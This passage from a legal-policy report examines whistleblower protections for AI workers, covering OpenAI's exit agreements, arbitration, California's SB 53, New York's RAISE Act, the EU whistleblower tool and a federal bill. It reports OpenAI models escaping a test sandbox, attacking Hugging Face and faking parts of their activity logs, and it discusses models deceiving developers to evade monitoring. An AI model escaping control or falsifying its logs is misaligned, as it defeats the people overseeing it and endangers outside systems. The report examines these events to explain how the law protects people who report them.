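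The ruling would help engineers who want to compare severance offers or complain together about unsafe working hours. It would help much less if they warned that a model endangers the public, because such a warning is only weakly linked to working conditions. Labour law also excludes supervisors, so a head of safety research who manages a team would probably have no protection.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and vested equity

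In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had backed a non-disparagement clause with a threat to former employees' equity. According to the passage of Vox's report that Willison quotes, the agreement forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives or to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity.

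Under OpenAI's documents, departing employees could keep equity they had already earned only if they signed a release within 60 days of leaving. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit documents expired after seven days. The company's documents also gave it wide power to block former employees from selling their equity. That power can matter nearly as much as cancellation, because employees of a private company can often sell only when the company arranges a sale.

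Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned in 2024 after losing trust in its leaders' ability to handle highly capable AI responsibly. He refused to sign the non-disparagement agreement, which put his equity at risk. TIME reported that the equity was worth about $2 million. Kokotajlo said it was hard to value but probably made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. Because he didn't sign, he could criticise OpenAI, but he was still bound by the confidentiality promise he made when he joined.

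OpenAI first said that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Futurism found this hard to reconcile with Kokotajlo's account, but both could be true, since a company can make a threat without carrying it out. Chief executive Sam Altman apologised and said he had not known about the provision. Days later, leaked documents showed that he and other senior executives had signed papers containing the equity terms, Gizmodo reported. His signature weakens the suggestion that junior staff had added the terms without approval, though it does not prove that he had read the papers closely.

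The company then wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed, so Kokotajlo could keep his equity. It also said it would remove the non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers and would not enforce existing ones unless both sides had promised not to criticise each other.

No court ruled on the exit agreements. Under Rule 21F-17 OpenAI could not have used them to stop a report to the SEC, and California's Act would have protected disclosures of unlawful acts in the workplace. It is less clear whether OpenAI could have cancelled the units of someone who criticised a lawful decision. California forbids employers to make workers sign a release to receive wages they are already owed, and a former employee could have argued that vested units were wages. OpenAI could have replied that they were an investment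 with conditions that the employee had accepted on joining. Few people would risk most of their savings to settle that question, especially with a week to decide.

OpenAI's reversal does not bind other companies, which can still try similar terms within the limits above. Even without a threat, vested equity can tie former staff to a company for years. Ho, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2026) that locked-up equity was a "huge proportion" of his net worth and that he worried about what would happen to it. People in that position may hesitate to criticise a company whose decisions determine when they can sell.

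### The complaint to the SEC

In June 2024 whistleblowers filed a formal complaint with the SEC about OpenAI's agreements, and in a letter of 1 July they urged its chairman, Gary Gensler, to investigate. The letter made four main allegations:

- The non-disparagement clauses had no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
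- The agreements required employees to keep the terms themselves secret.
- Employees had to give up the payments that Congress offers to whistleblowers.

The SEC had penalised other companies over each kind of term. The last kind removes a large incentive, because the SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in successful cases with penalties above $1 million. According to Whistleblower Network News, the complainants' lawyers also argued that the agreements might breach the trade secret statute.

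OpenAI said that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights and that it had already changed its departure process. In a statement carried in ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, Senator Chuck Grassley said the agreements appeared to have a "chilling effect" on employees' right to speak up. Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August with concerns that the agreements might be stifling reports to regulators. The SEC responded to the complaint, but The Washington Post could not determine whether it had opened an investigation (*OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*).

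### Compulsory arbitration

An arbitration clause sends disputes between a worker and a company to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The clause does not forbid the worker to warn anyone, but if the company retaliates, no jury hears the worker's claim, and courts can rarely overturn the arbitrator's decision. The hearing is normally closed, so other employees and the public may never hear about the original warning. Companies defend arbitration as quicker and cheaper than litigation.

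The Federal Arbitration Act makes most employment arbitration clauses enforceable and overrides many state attempts to restrict them. California tried to ban employers from requiring workers to accept arbitration as a condition of employment, but the Ninth Circuit held in 2023 that federal law overrode the ban.

Whether an engineer can avoid arbitration therefore depends on the law behind the claim. Sarbanes-Oxley bars employers from enforcing an arbitration clause signed before the dispute against a retaliation claim under section 806. Two federal appeals courts have held that Dodd-Frank's protection for people who report to the SEC contains no such ban. Under section 4712, which covers employees of most federal contractors, no agreement may waive the section's rights and remedies. The Fifth Circuit nonetheless sent a section 4712 claim to arbitration in 2020, reasoning that an arbitrator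 could still award those remedies. Claims under California's whistleblower law can usually go to arbitration too.

An arbitration clause does not bind a government agency that never signed it. The engineer can still complain to the Labor Department or an inspector general, who can investigate, but may have to arbitrate any claim the agency does not resolve. Sayidali and colleagues note that the pending federal AI bills would bar arbitration clauses signed before a dispute.

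### The case for confidentiality

AI companies have secrets worth protecting. A model's weights are the numbers it learns during training, and anyone who copies them gets much of its value without paying to train it. Governments also worry about this theft. Stealing a trade secret can bring up to ten years in prison, or fifteen if the thief means to benefit a foreign government. A detailed account of how a model escaped its test environment could also show attackers how to repeat the break-in.

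The Information reports that AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic among them, have lobbied against bills that would protect whistleblowers, on the ground that trade secrets could leak. The same concern affects outside evaluators whom the companies invite in. Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what these evaluators could publish, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026).

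These reasons do not justify a general ban on criticism. OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement terms in 2024 while keeping its confidentiality agreements, and a former employee can call a safety plan inadequate without revealing how a model works. These reasons also do not require a nondisclosure clause that covers every internal fact. A narrower clause could forbid sharing weights, source code, training methods or working attack techniques, while allowing confidential reports of serious risks to named government bodies. It could let officials with suitable security arrangements see technical details when a warning depends on them. Classified information would need separate treatment, because the laws that protect it apply even if the contract permits disclosure.

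A narrower confidentiality clause would help less with disclosures to outside safety groups. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It accused them of mishandling sensitive information, and press reports said they had allegedly shared it with an outside AI safety organisation. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Even a narrow clause might cover that kind of detail.

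The researchers denied acting outside their jobs. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter, described in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang said she had opened an executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and gave few further details.

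Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, said he knew of no law protecting disclosures to external safety organisations and thought there probably should not be one. There is a good argument for his view, because an outside group may have no legal duty to keep secrets and a company cannot check the security of every group its staff may trust. The argument is weaker when the company has invited the evaluator in. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, objects that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly dismissed people for allegedly doing so. Written terms naming the approved evaluators and the information staff may give them would have made the dispute easier to judge. Without knowing what the three shared, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI was protecting a real secret.

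### The companies' own whistleblowing policies

OpenAI published a whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after the row over its exit agreements, and Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* raised the question of how much of it was public relations. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) gave staff a responsibility to report suspected violations of law or company policy. In the revised *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January 2026, the company promises to protect staff from retaliation for raising concerns in good faith. Its announcement of the revision lists AI safety among the subjects that employees may raise.

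In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which campaigns for companies to publish these policies, called the revised policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. The group had sent OpenAI detailed criticism of the earlier version, so it was partly judging the response to its own advice.

Anthropic's published policy is narrower and covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's commitments on testing and safeguards for more capable models. Staff can report anonymously through an outside service, and research partners appear able to use it too, according to AIWI. Separate policies cover other misconduct, but they were not public when AIWI reviewed this one. If releasing the escaped model complied with the Responsible Scaling Policy, an Anthropic engineer who objected would have to rely on those other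 policies. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also describes an emergency alert system and a general forum for safety concerns.

Other companies had disclosed less by late 2025. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, xAI said it had a whistleblowing policy but had not published it, and the Chinese company Z.ai declined to answer (*Indicator Whistleblowing policies*, 2025). Google's public code of conduct forbids retaliation against workers who report possible violations of the code.

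Employees would find it hard to enforce these promises in court. The California Supreme Court held in 2000 that a company's written policies can become part of an employment contract, but it also ruled that year that an employer can end a policy with no fixed end date after a reasonable time and with reasonable notice. Many employees also sign a statement that the company may dismiss them at any time, and courts usually give that express term more weight than a promise implied from a policy. If the employee has signed an arbitration clause, a private arbitrator would probably decide whether the company had broken its promise.

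A published policy is more useful to someone who has a statutory claim. If OpenAI dismissed an engineer without following its own procedure for handling concerns, the engineer could use that failure as evidence that the stated reason for the dismissal was false.

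## Whistleblower laws written for AI in California, New York and the European Union

AI companies can rewrite their own whistleblowing policies, so California has put some protections into law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026). The European Union instead extended its general whistleblower rules to cover breaches of its AI Act.

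Regulators need information from insiders because companies can keep much of what they know private. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that a US company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to tell the public. SB 53 requires some disclosure but gives California no systematic way to check that companies comply. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) argues that enforcement will therefore depend on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

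### Whom SB 53 protects, and for which reports

California's *SB 53* (2025) added whistleblower rules to the Labor Code as sections 1107 to 1107.2. They apply to every "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Some duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

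Only some of a developer's staff have protection. A "covered employee" is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this causes death, injury or property damage.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
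- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

A covered employee may report a catastrophic risk that creates a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, or a violation of the Act's rules on transparency and safety. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the information shows such a danger or violation.

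A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The definition excludes information already publicly available in similar form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

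Reports of violations don't have to meet this threshold, so they are easier to protect. The Act requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Developers of any size must report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days, and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If managers at a large developer skip a test that its framework requires, a covered employee can report this without showing that anyone is likely to die. Before 2026, skipping the test would often have violated only company policy.

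An employee can report inside the company to a manager they answer to, or to a covered colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem. Outside the company, they can report to the attorney general or federal authorities. The list does not include journalists, outside safety groups or the Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives the companies' own incident reports. An employee who wants to inform the office about a danger would be safer telling the attorney general, who may pass the report to other state agencies, the legislature or the federal government.

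SB 53 also forbids a developer to make or enforce a contract that prevents a covered employee from making these disclosures. The ban covers reports of dangers that break no law, which the immunity in federal trade secret law does not cover. But SB 53 does not grant immunity from a federal trade secret claim, so an employee should include only the technical detail needed to explain the danger.

### The anonymous channel and the remedies

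Every large developer must have a reasonable internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. To use it, an employee needs only a good-faith belief, a lower standard than reasonable cause. The company must update the person each month on its investigation and its response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing. A middle manager therefore cannot lawfully keep a warning from the board indefinitely, though the board may disagree with it.

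Developers of any size must tell covered employees about their rights, either through workplace notices or in writing at least once a year.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and the court applies the same two-step test of cause as under Sarbanes-Oxley.

The employee can also ask a court for a temporary order, for example to stop a dismissal, while the case continues. The court must grant suitable relief if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred, and must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other covered employees from using their rights. The order stays in force during an appeal. Temporary orders matter because an engineer who wins a case three years later may be too late to influence the AI release that caused the dispute.

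Under SB 53, courts may award legal fees to an employee who wins, but the law has no express provision for back pay or damages. An employee who reported a violation of law can also sue under section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower statute, which does provide damages. An employee who reported a danger that broke no law cannot rely on that statute, so a court would have to decide what money, if any, SB 53 allows. SB 53's civil penalties of up to $1 million apply to failures to publish, to report incidents and to follow a framework, but not to retaliation.

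### The September 2025 amendments

Lawmakers considerably weakened the bill on 5 September 2025, shortly before its final passage, to meet opponents' concerns. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes. The one that most directly reduced whistleblower protection was to exclude contractors. The committee noted that this left outside auditors unprotected, along with red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses.

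Other amendments reduced what an employee could report. They excluded models below the computing threshold, limited some types of critical safety incident to those that cause actual harm, and added the exceptions for public information, share prices and lawful federal activity. They also excused misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith.

The amendments removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Without audits, the state relies more on insiders to learn whether a company follows its own framework, but the amendments also reduced the number of insiders who could safely speak up.

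*California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the weakening to technology industry lobbying. Three months later, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised the late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards.

### Is the protection an illusion?

The most detailed criticism is *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025). Luskin welcomes the internal reporting channel and the duty to inform staff of their rights, but argues that the law's qualifications will make cases long, costly and hard to win. The definition of a covered employee leaves out much of the workforce, and the 50-person and $1 billion thresholds have no precedent in whistleblower law. Dodd-Frank, for example, protects people who report securities violations of any size. Luskin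 also objects that SB 53 permits arbitration agreements and does not specify compensation.

The objection to the thresholds is strong because SB 53 would not protect an engineer who warned that a model could help someone poison twenty people, even if the evidence was excellent. Even for a larger danger, the company's lawyers could dispute whether the engineer had reasonable cause to expect 51 serious injuries rather than 40. The engineer would have to judge this before reporting, probably without a lawyer who understands the technology.

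Some of Luskin's other objections are weaker. SB 53 already lets a covered employee report a danger that has not yet caused harm, which Luskin says the law should allow. The definition of a critical safety incident mainly determines whose job qualifies. Luskin also finds it unclear whether "the Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. It probably means California's, because the Act lets employees use the state attorney general's hotline, and the federal attorney general would count as a "federal authority" anyway. Whether a member of Congress would also count is less certain.

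Luskin also worries that SB 53 says little about confidentiality for people who report to the state. But the existing hotline law requires officials to keep the caller's identity confidential during their initial review, and SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law.

In KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, still thinks the law is strong but does not consider the work finished. Newsom had vetoed his more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and Wiener says he worked with the governor on one that would be "meaningful and impactful" and that Newsom would sign. Anthropic supported the bill and told legislators that the bill offered "clear whistleblower protections" for reports of violations and of substantial dangers. The company also argued that common rules would stop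 competitors from gaining an advantage by cutting back on safety and disclosure.

Business groups including the California Chamber of Commerce made nearly the opposite complaint to Luskin's, arguing that existing law already protected AI whistleblowers and that one industry should not have its own standard. They also said "specific and substantial danger" was too subjective for research, where experts often disagree about risk. They have a point about subjectivity, although courts have applied similar wording in government employees' cases for decades. Their claim about existing law is weaker. They cited Sarbanes-Oxley as protecting reports of substantial and specific dangers, but its whistleblower section covers fraud and breaches of SEC rules, and California's general statute covers only violations of law.

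Whether SB 53 offers real protection therefore depends on who is reporting. A safety tester with evidence that a developer violated its own framework has a good claim, but a contractor with the same evidence has none.

### A model that escapes but injures no one

On 10 August 2026 California legislators held a hearing about the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped models. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told them the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A company usually has to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury.

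That ruling concerned the company's duty to report, and an employee's protection does not depend on it. The engineer in the running example tests models for safety and so is almost certainly a covered employee. The escape does not have to be a catastrophe itself, because the engineer can present it as evidence of what the model might do after release. The model has already evaded control and carried out a cyberattack, and the definition of catastrophic risk includes both.

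The engineer would still have to connect the escape to harm on the required scale. Such an incident can grow fast. The Hugging Face attack involved about 700 AI agents, and the company counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. But an attack on a company that hosts software is not obviously a danger to life. A stronger report would name a system that the model could plausibly reach, such as a hospital network, and explain why an attack on it could seriously injure more than 50 people. The engineer could rely on the $1 billion threshold instead, but the danger would still have to be to public health or safety.

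The engineer might do better to report a violation. If the company's framework required it to contain the model or delay the release, going ahead would break the Act whether or not anyone was in danger. A company may also have to report deception by a model, even if it injures no one. Outside investigators found that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The Act excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking ability. An employee could argue that faking logs was different from hacking and that OpenAI should have reported it, though this became harder to argue once the state office had taken the opposite view.

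### A risk seen from outside the safety team

An engineer who maintains the company's servers might notice that someone has switched off the monitoring of a powerful model. SB 53 would not protect the engineer for warning only about the danger, because the engineer's job does not involve safety incidents.

Some jobs are harder to classify. A security engineer who guards model weights would probably qualify, because theft of the weights can be a critical safety incident. A product engineer who spends a week fixing a flaw found in a safety test is arguably "addressing" risk, but may not be "responsible" for it. A company could try to use job descriptions to limit how many employees are covered. An employee could respond that actual duties should count for more than titles, and that the Act requires courts to interpret it liberally. Since the company must notify covered employees of their rights,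 a notice would be useful evidence that it considered someone covered.

The server engineer has more protection if the missing monitoring breaks the company's published framework. SB 53 expressly preserves the right of employees outside the risk staff to report violations of the Act under section 1102.5. Any employee in California is therefore protected when reporting that a large developer has broken its framework, although only risk staff are protected when the danger they report breaks no law. For most employees, this may be the most useful thing SB 53 has done.

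A dispute over an OpenAI model shows what such a report might look like. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the group had misread the framework, but accepted that the wording was "ambiguous". An OpenAI product engineer who made the same allegation to the attorney general would have had a fair claim to protection, because the law requires only reasonable cause and an ambiguous document can have more than one reasonable reading. SB 53 does not protect outside groups like the Midas Project.

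### A contractor's report

SB 53 protects only employees. If an outside red-teamer finds that a company's model will help design a biological weapon, the company could end the contract the next day without breaching the Act, even though the red-teamer may have better evidence than anyone on its staff.

If the red-teamer works for a testing firm, section 1102.5 may stop that firm from punishing a report of a legal violation. It would not stop the AI company from ending its contract with the firm, which might then have no work for the red-teamer. A self-employed tester would not have that protection.

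Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, but the office does not have to review their reports, and reporting there does not protect them from retaliation. The red-teamer could instead give the evidence to a covered employee, who could report it with protection. The warning might then reach the attorney general, but the red-teamer could still lose the contract.

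The removal of contractors from SB 53's protections matters because AI companies rely on outsiders to examine their most dangerous models. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research access to 18 days of activity, and they agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Investigators who need a company's permission have a reason to accept such limits, and SB 53 doesn't protect them if they later decide the public should know more.

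### New York's RAISE Act and the attorney general's appeal

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish their safety measures and report safety incidents quickly. The state attorney general can then sue developers that do not comply.

An early version of New York's RAISE Act banned retaliation against employees who disclosed AI risks, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Whistleblower Network News. The enacted law appears to have no such provision. A California Assembly committee described the act as protecting both employees and contractors, but it was citing an earlier version.

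New York has less need for a special rule because Labor Law section 740 already protects warnings of a substantial and specific danger. It sets no minimum number of casualties and applies whether or not safety is part of the employee's job. If the server engineer worked in New York, a warning about the unmonitored model could be protected even if the company had broken no law. Section 740 also covers some independent contractors, so a self-employed red-teamer might qualify. Because the section covers violations of law in general, it will cover reports that a developer has violated the RAISE Act once that act takes effect.

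California's law is the strongest among the states in some features, such as the anonymous channel and the heavy burden of proof on employers, but New York's protects more people and covers reports about a wider range of dangers. Bloomberg Government's opinion piece *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* nevertheless calls California's "imperfect law" the strongest state law.

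In September 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through her office's whistleblower portal. Anyone with relevant inside knowledge can use it, anonymously if they wish, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), a local news report. Her office did not name a company or an investigation. It said it could act under the SHIELD Act, New York's data security law, and under its wider powers over privacy, hacking and fraud, which can cover breaches of federal laws such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. An engineer could therefore report that a model had broken into another firm's systems before the RAISE Act takes effect.

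The portal gives workers a place to report but no new right against retaliation. Workers who go straight to the portal could lose protection under section 740, which usually requires an employee to try to notify a supervisor first. However, telling a supervisor first makes the employee an obvious suspect when investigators arrive. Anonymity reduces the risk of retaliation, but if the company guesses who made the report, the employee may struggle to prove that the company knew.

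### The European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems and general-purpose models, and the European Commission's AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The office opened its whistleblower tool in November 2025, but legal protection for people who reported breaches of the Act did not begin until 2 August 2026, as Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) explains. Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* pointed out that early whistleblowers remained exposed to retaliation until then. The Commission acknowledged the gap and emphasised the tool's encryption.

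In the European Union, protection now comes from the Whistleblower Directive of 2019, which member states implement through their own laws. It covers people who learn of a breach through their work and have reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true. They can report inside the company or go directly to an authority. If the employer treats them badly after they report, it must prove that it had other, justified reasons for doing so. Unlike SB 53, the Directive also protects some disclosures to the press, for example when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent.

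It also protects more kinds of worker than SB 53, including contractors, and a red-teamer working in Europe would not need to belong to a company's safety staff to be protected. But the report must concern a breach of EU law. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so many serious dangers will involve a breach. The main difficulty is that the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so a company could argue that a model's escape during testing broke no rule.

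*Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) says the tool accepts reports from employees, contractors, shareholders, managers and others with a professional connection to a developer. They can write in any official EU language and attach documents. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes a secure inbox where they can follow progress and answer questions anonymously. AIWI says the AI Office will advise people on whether the channel suits their case and refer matters outside its remit to national authorities.

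Outsiders, such as watchdog groups, can use a separate form, the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*, to accuse a company of breaking the AI Act. The form requires identification and contact details, so an employee who chose it by mistake would give up anonymity.

An engineer in San Francisco could use the whistleblower tool if the company offers its model in Europe. But the Directive would probably offer little protection against dismissal in California, and SB 53 does not list foreign regulators among the permitted recipients. The engineer would be safer sending the same evidence to California's attorney general first.

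### Use of the channels so far

As of early December 2026, no reports through SB 53's channels, New York's AI appeal or the EU tool were publicly known, but some may have been made, because all three systems keep reports confidential. No court was known to have ruled on SB 53's whistleblower provisions. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI had already disclosed the incident itself.

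In June 2026 a former engineer at xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued the company in California state court, in a case that may show how the state's courts treat safety warnings. He says xAI fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about Grok's safety and discriminatory bias, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he now leads an AI safety think tank. SB 53 could help him only if the retaliation happened after the law took effect, his job included managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and his warnings concerned a catastrophic risk or a violation of the Act. A complaint that a chatbot is biased would not normally meet the last condition.

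Pressure to change SB 53 is growing. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with it. OpenAI has asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the Act's definitions of covered models and developers, but it has no such duty for the definition of a covered employee.

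The attorney general must also publish anonymised information about covered employees' reports every year, starting on 1 January 2027. This should be the first official data on how people use SB 53, but it will include only reports that the attorney general has reviewed, so it may omit warnings that employees send through a company's internal channel or to a federal authority.

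## The AI Whistleblower Protection Act and rival federal proposals

SB 53 protects workers in only one state, and no federal law yet protects AI workers specifically. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), a U.S. Senate bill, would be the first. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Senate Amendment 6115 to the annual defence bill and section 113 of the draft Great American AI Act, both proposed later, contain similar protections. None of the three proposals was law in early December 2026.

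### What workers could report under S. 1792

The bill protects reports about an "AI violation" or an "AI security vulnerability". The definition of an AI violation has two limbs:

- a breach of any federal statute or regulation, if it is connected with developing, deploying or using AI or happens while someone is doing so
- any "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security

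The first limb does not cover state law. An employee who reported that a company had broken the safety framework SB 53 requires it to follow would have to rely on California's protection or the second limb. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* but want it to cover state AI laws too, because states are legislating faster than Congress.

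The second limb protects warnings about lawful conduct. It sets no minimum number of casualties, and it covers national security, which the contractor provisions and SB 53 do not mention. That could help the engineer whose model broke into another firm's servers, because it is much easier to describe a model with that ability as a danger to national security than to describe the break-in as a danger to public health.

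An AI security vulnerability is a lapse in security that could let someone, including a foreign entity, acquire "emerging" AI technology by theft or other means. Emerging technology is any system that matches or exceeds the state of the art at the time. An employee who found a leading model's weights on a poorly protected server could report it without showing that anyone was in danger. The same report about a much older model might not qualify. Because the clause is about people stealing AI, it does not clearly cover the escaped model. The engineer could use it by showing that a thief could get in through the same flaw, or that the model had copied itself onto the other firm's computers.

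### Who could report, and to whom

S. 1792 covers current and former employees and independent contractors in any job, so it would protect both a server engineer and a self-employed red-teamer who warned about a danger. But the bill binds only an "employer", meaning someone who pays the person for work. If a nonprofit's evaluator tests a model for an AI company but isn't paid by it, the company is not the evaluator's employer. A volunteer tester might argue that free access to an expensive model counts as "any compensation", but that would be an uncertain basis for a lawsuit.

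Inside the company, a worker could report to a supervisor or to anyone they reasonably believe has authority to investigate or address the problem. A worker who was reasonably mistaken about a colleague's authority could therefore still be protected. An engineer could report to a product manager who supervises them, even if the manager's main job was to get the model released.

Outside the company, workers could report to the Attorney General, an appropriate regulatory official, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, may not qualify because it mainly writes voluntary standards and does not regulate. An engineer who sent its scientists a warning would be safer sending it to a member of Congress too.

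The bill also protects people who testify or assist in official investigations. Gitau and colleagues point out that it does not expressly protect someone who helps a colleague make a report or who refuses an order they believe to be illegal.

Every protected act must be "lawful", which could exclude some disclosures of trade secrets. Federal trade secret law gives immunity for confidential reports of suspected violations of law, but the bill's second limb covers dangers that break no law. A company could argue that an employee who gave Congress secret test results to show such a danger had acted unlawfully and lost protection. The employee could reply that Congress would not protect a warning while forbidding disclosure of the evidence for it. An express immunity in the bill would resolve the dispute.

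### Complaints, deadlines and remedies

A worker who suffers retaliation must first complain to the Labor Department. The bill borrows its procedure, including the contributing-factor test, from the whistleblower law for airline workers. The department must notify everyone the complaint names, including the employer, so a worker cannot complain anonymously. If the department has not issued a final decision within 180 days, the worker can sue in federal court and ask for a jury, unless the worker caused the delay in bad faith. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* compares this option to the one under Sarbanes-Oxley and argues that it protects workers from long administrative delays.

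The bill's time limits for suing are confusing. It bars a lawsuit more than six years after the retaliation, or more than three years after the worker knew or should have known the important facts, and in every case after ten years. Gitau and colleagues read this as allowing whichever of the first two periods ends later, but the bill states each as a separate bar, which suggests that a worker must meet both deadlines. Their reading would, however, give a purpose to the ten-year limit, which would otherwise never matter. An engineer who learned the reason for a dismissal on 1 March 2028 should still plan to sue by 1 March 2031.

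A much shorter deadline may apply to the complaint that workers must first file with the Labor Department. S. 1792 sets no deadline for that complaint, and the airline law whose procedure it borrows allows only 90 days. Sarbanes-Oxley uses the same procedure but sets its own limit of 180 days. Unless Congress adds a deadline to S. 1792, a worker who relied on the three-year period could lose the case by filing the complaint after 90 days.

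A worker who wins would receive:

- reinstatement with the same seniority
- twice the back pay owed, with interest
- compensation for other losses, including legal costs
- any other appropriate remedy

Gitau and colleagues object that this relief arrives only after the worker has won. They may be too pessimistic, because the airline procedure lets the department order reinstatement once it finds reasonable cause, even while the employer contests the finding. But courts have disagreed about whether they can enforce these early orders.

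No contract, policy or condition of employment may waive the bill's rights and remedies. The ban expressly includes agreements that require arbitration or mediation before a worker seeks relief. That wording would make it much harder for a court to rule as the Fifth Circuit did on section 4712.

### When a forecast of harm is "specific"

Most warnings about advanced AI concern harm that has not happened yet. The bill allows for this by covering dangers that AI "may pose" and requiring only a reasonable belief from the worker. Sayidali and colleagues add that courts applying the "substantial and specific" standard have not required a catastrophe.

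Suppose the engineer reports that the model escaped in two of fifty tests and that the company will release it next month to customers that include hospitals. The warning should qualify even though no patient has been harmed, because it includes the behaviour, how often it occurs, the release date and the people at risk.

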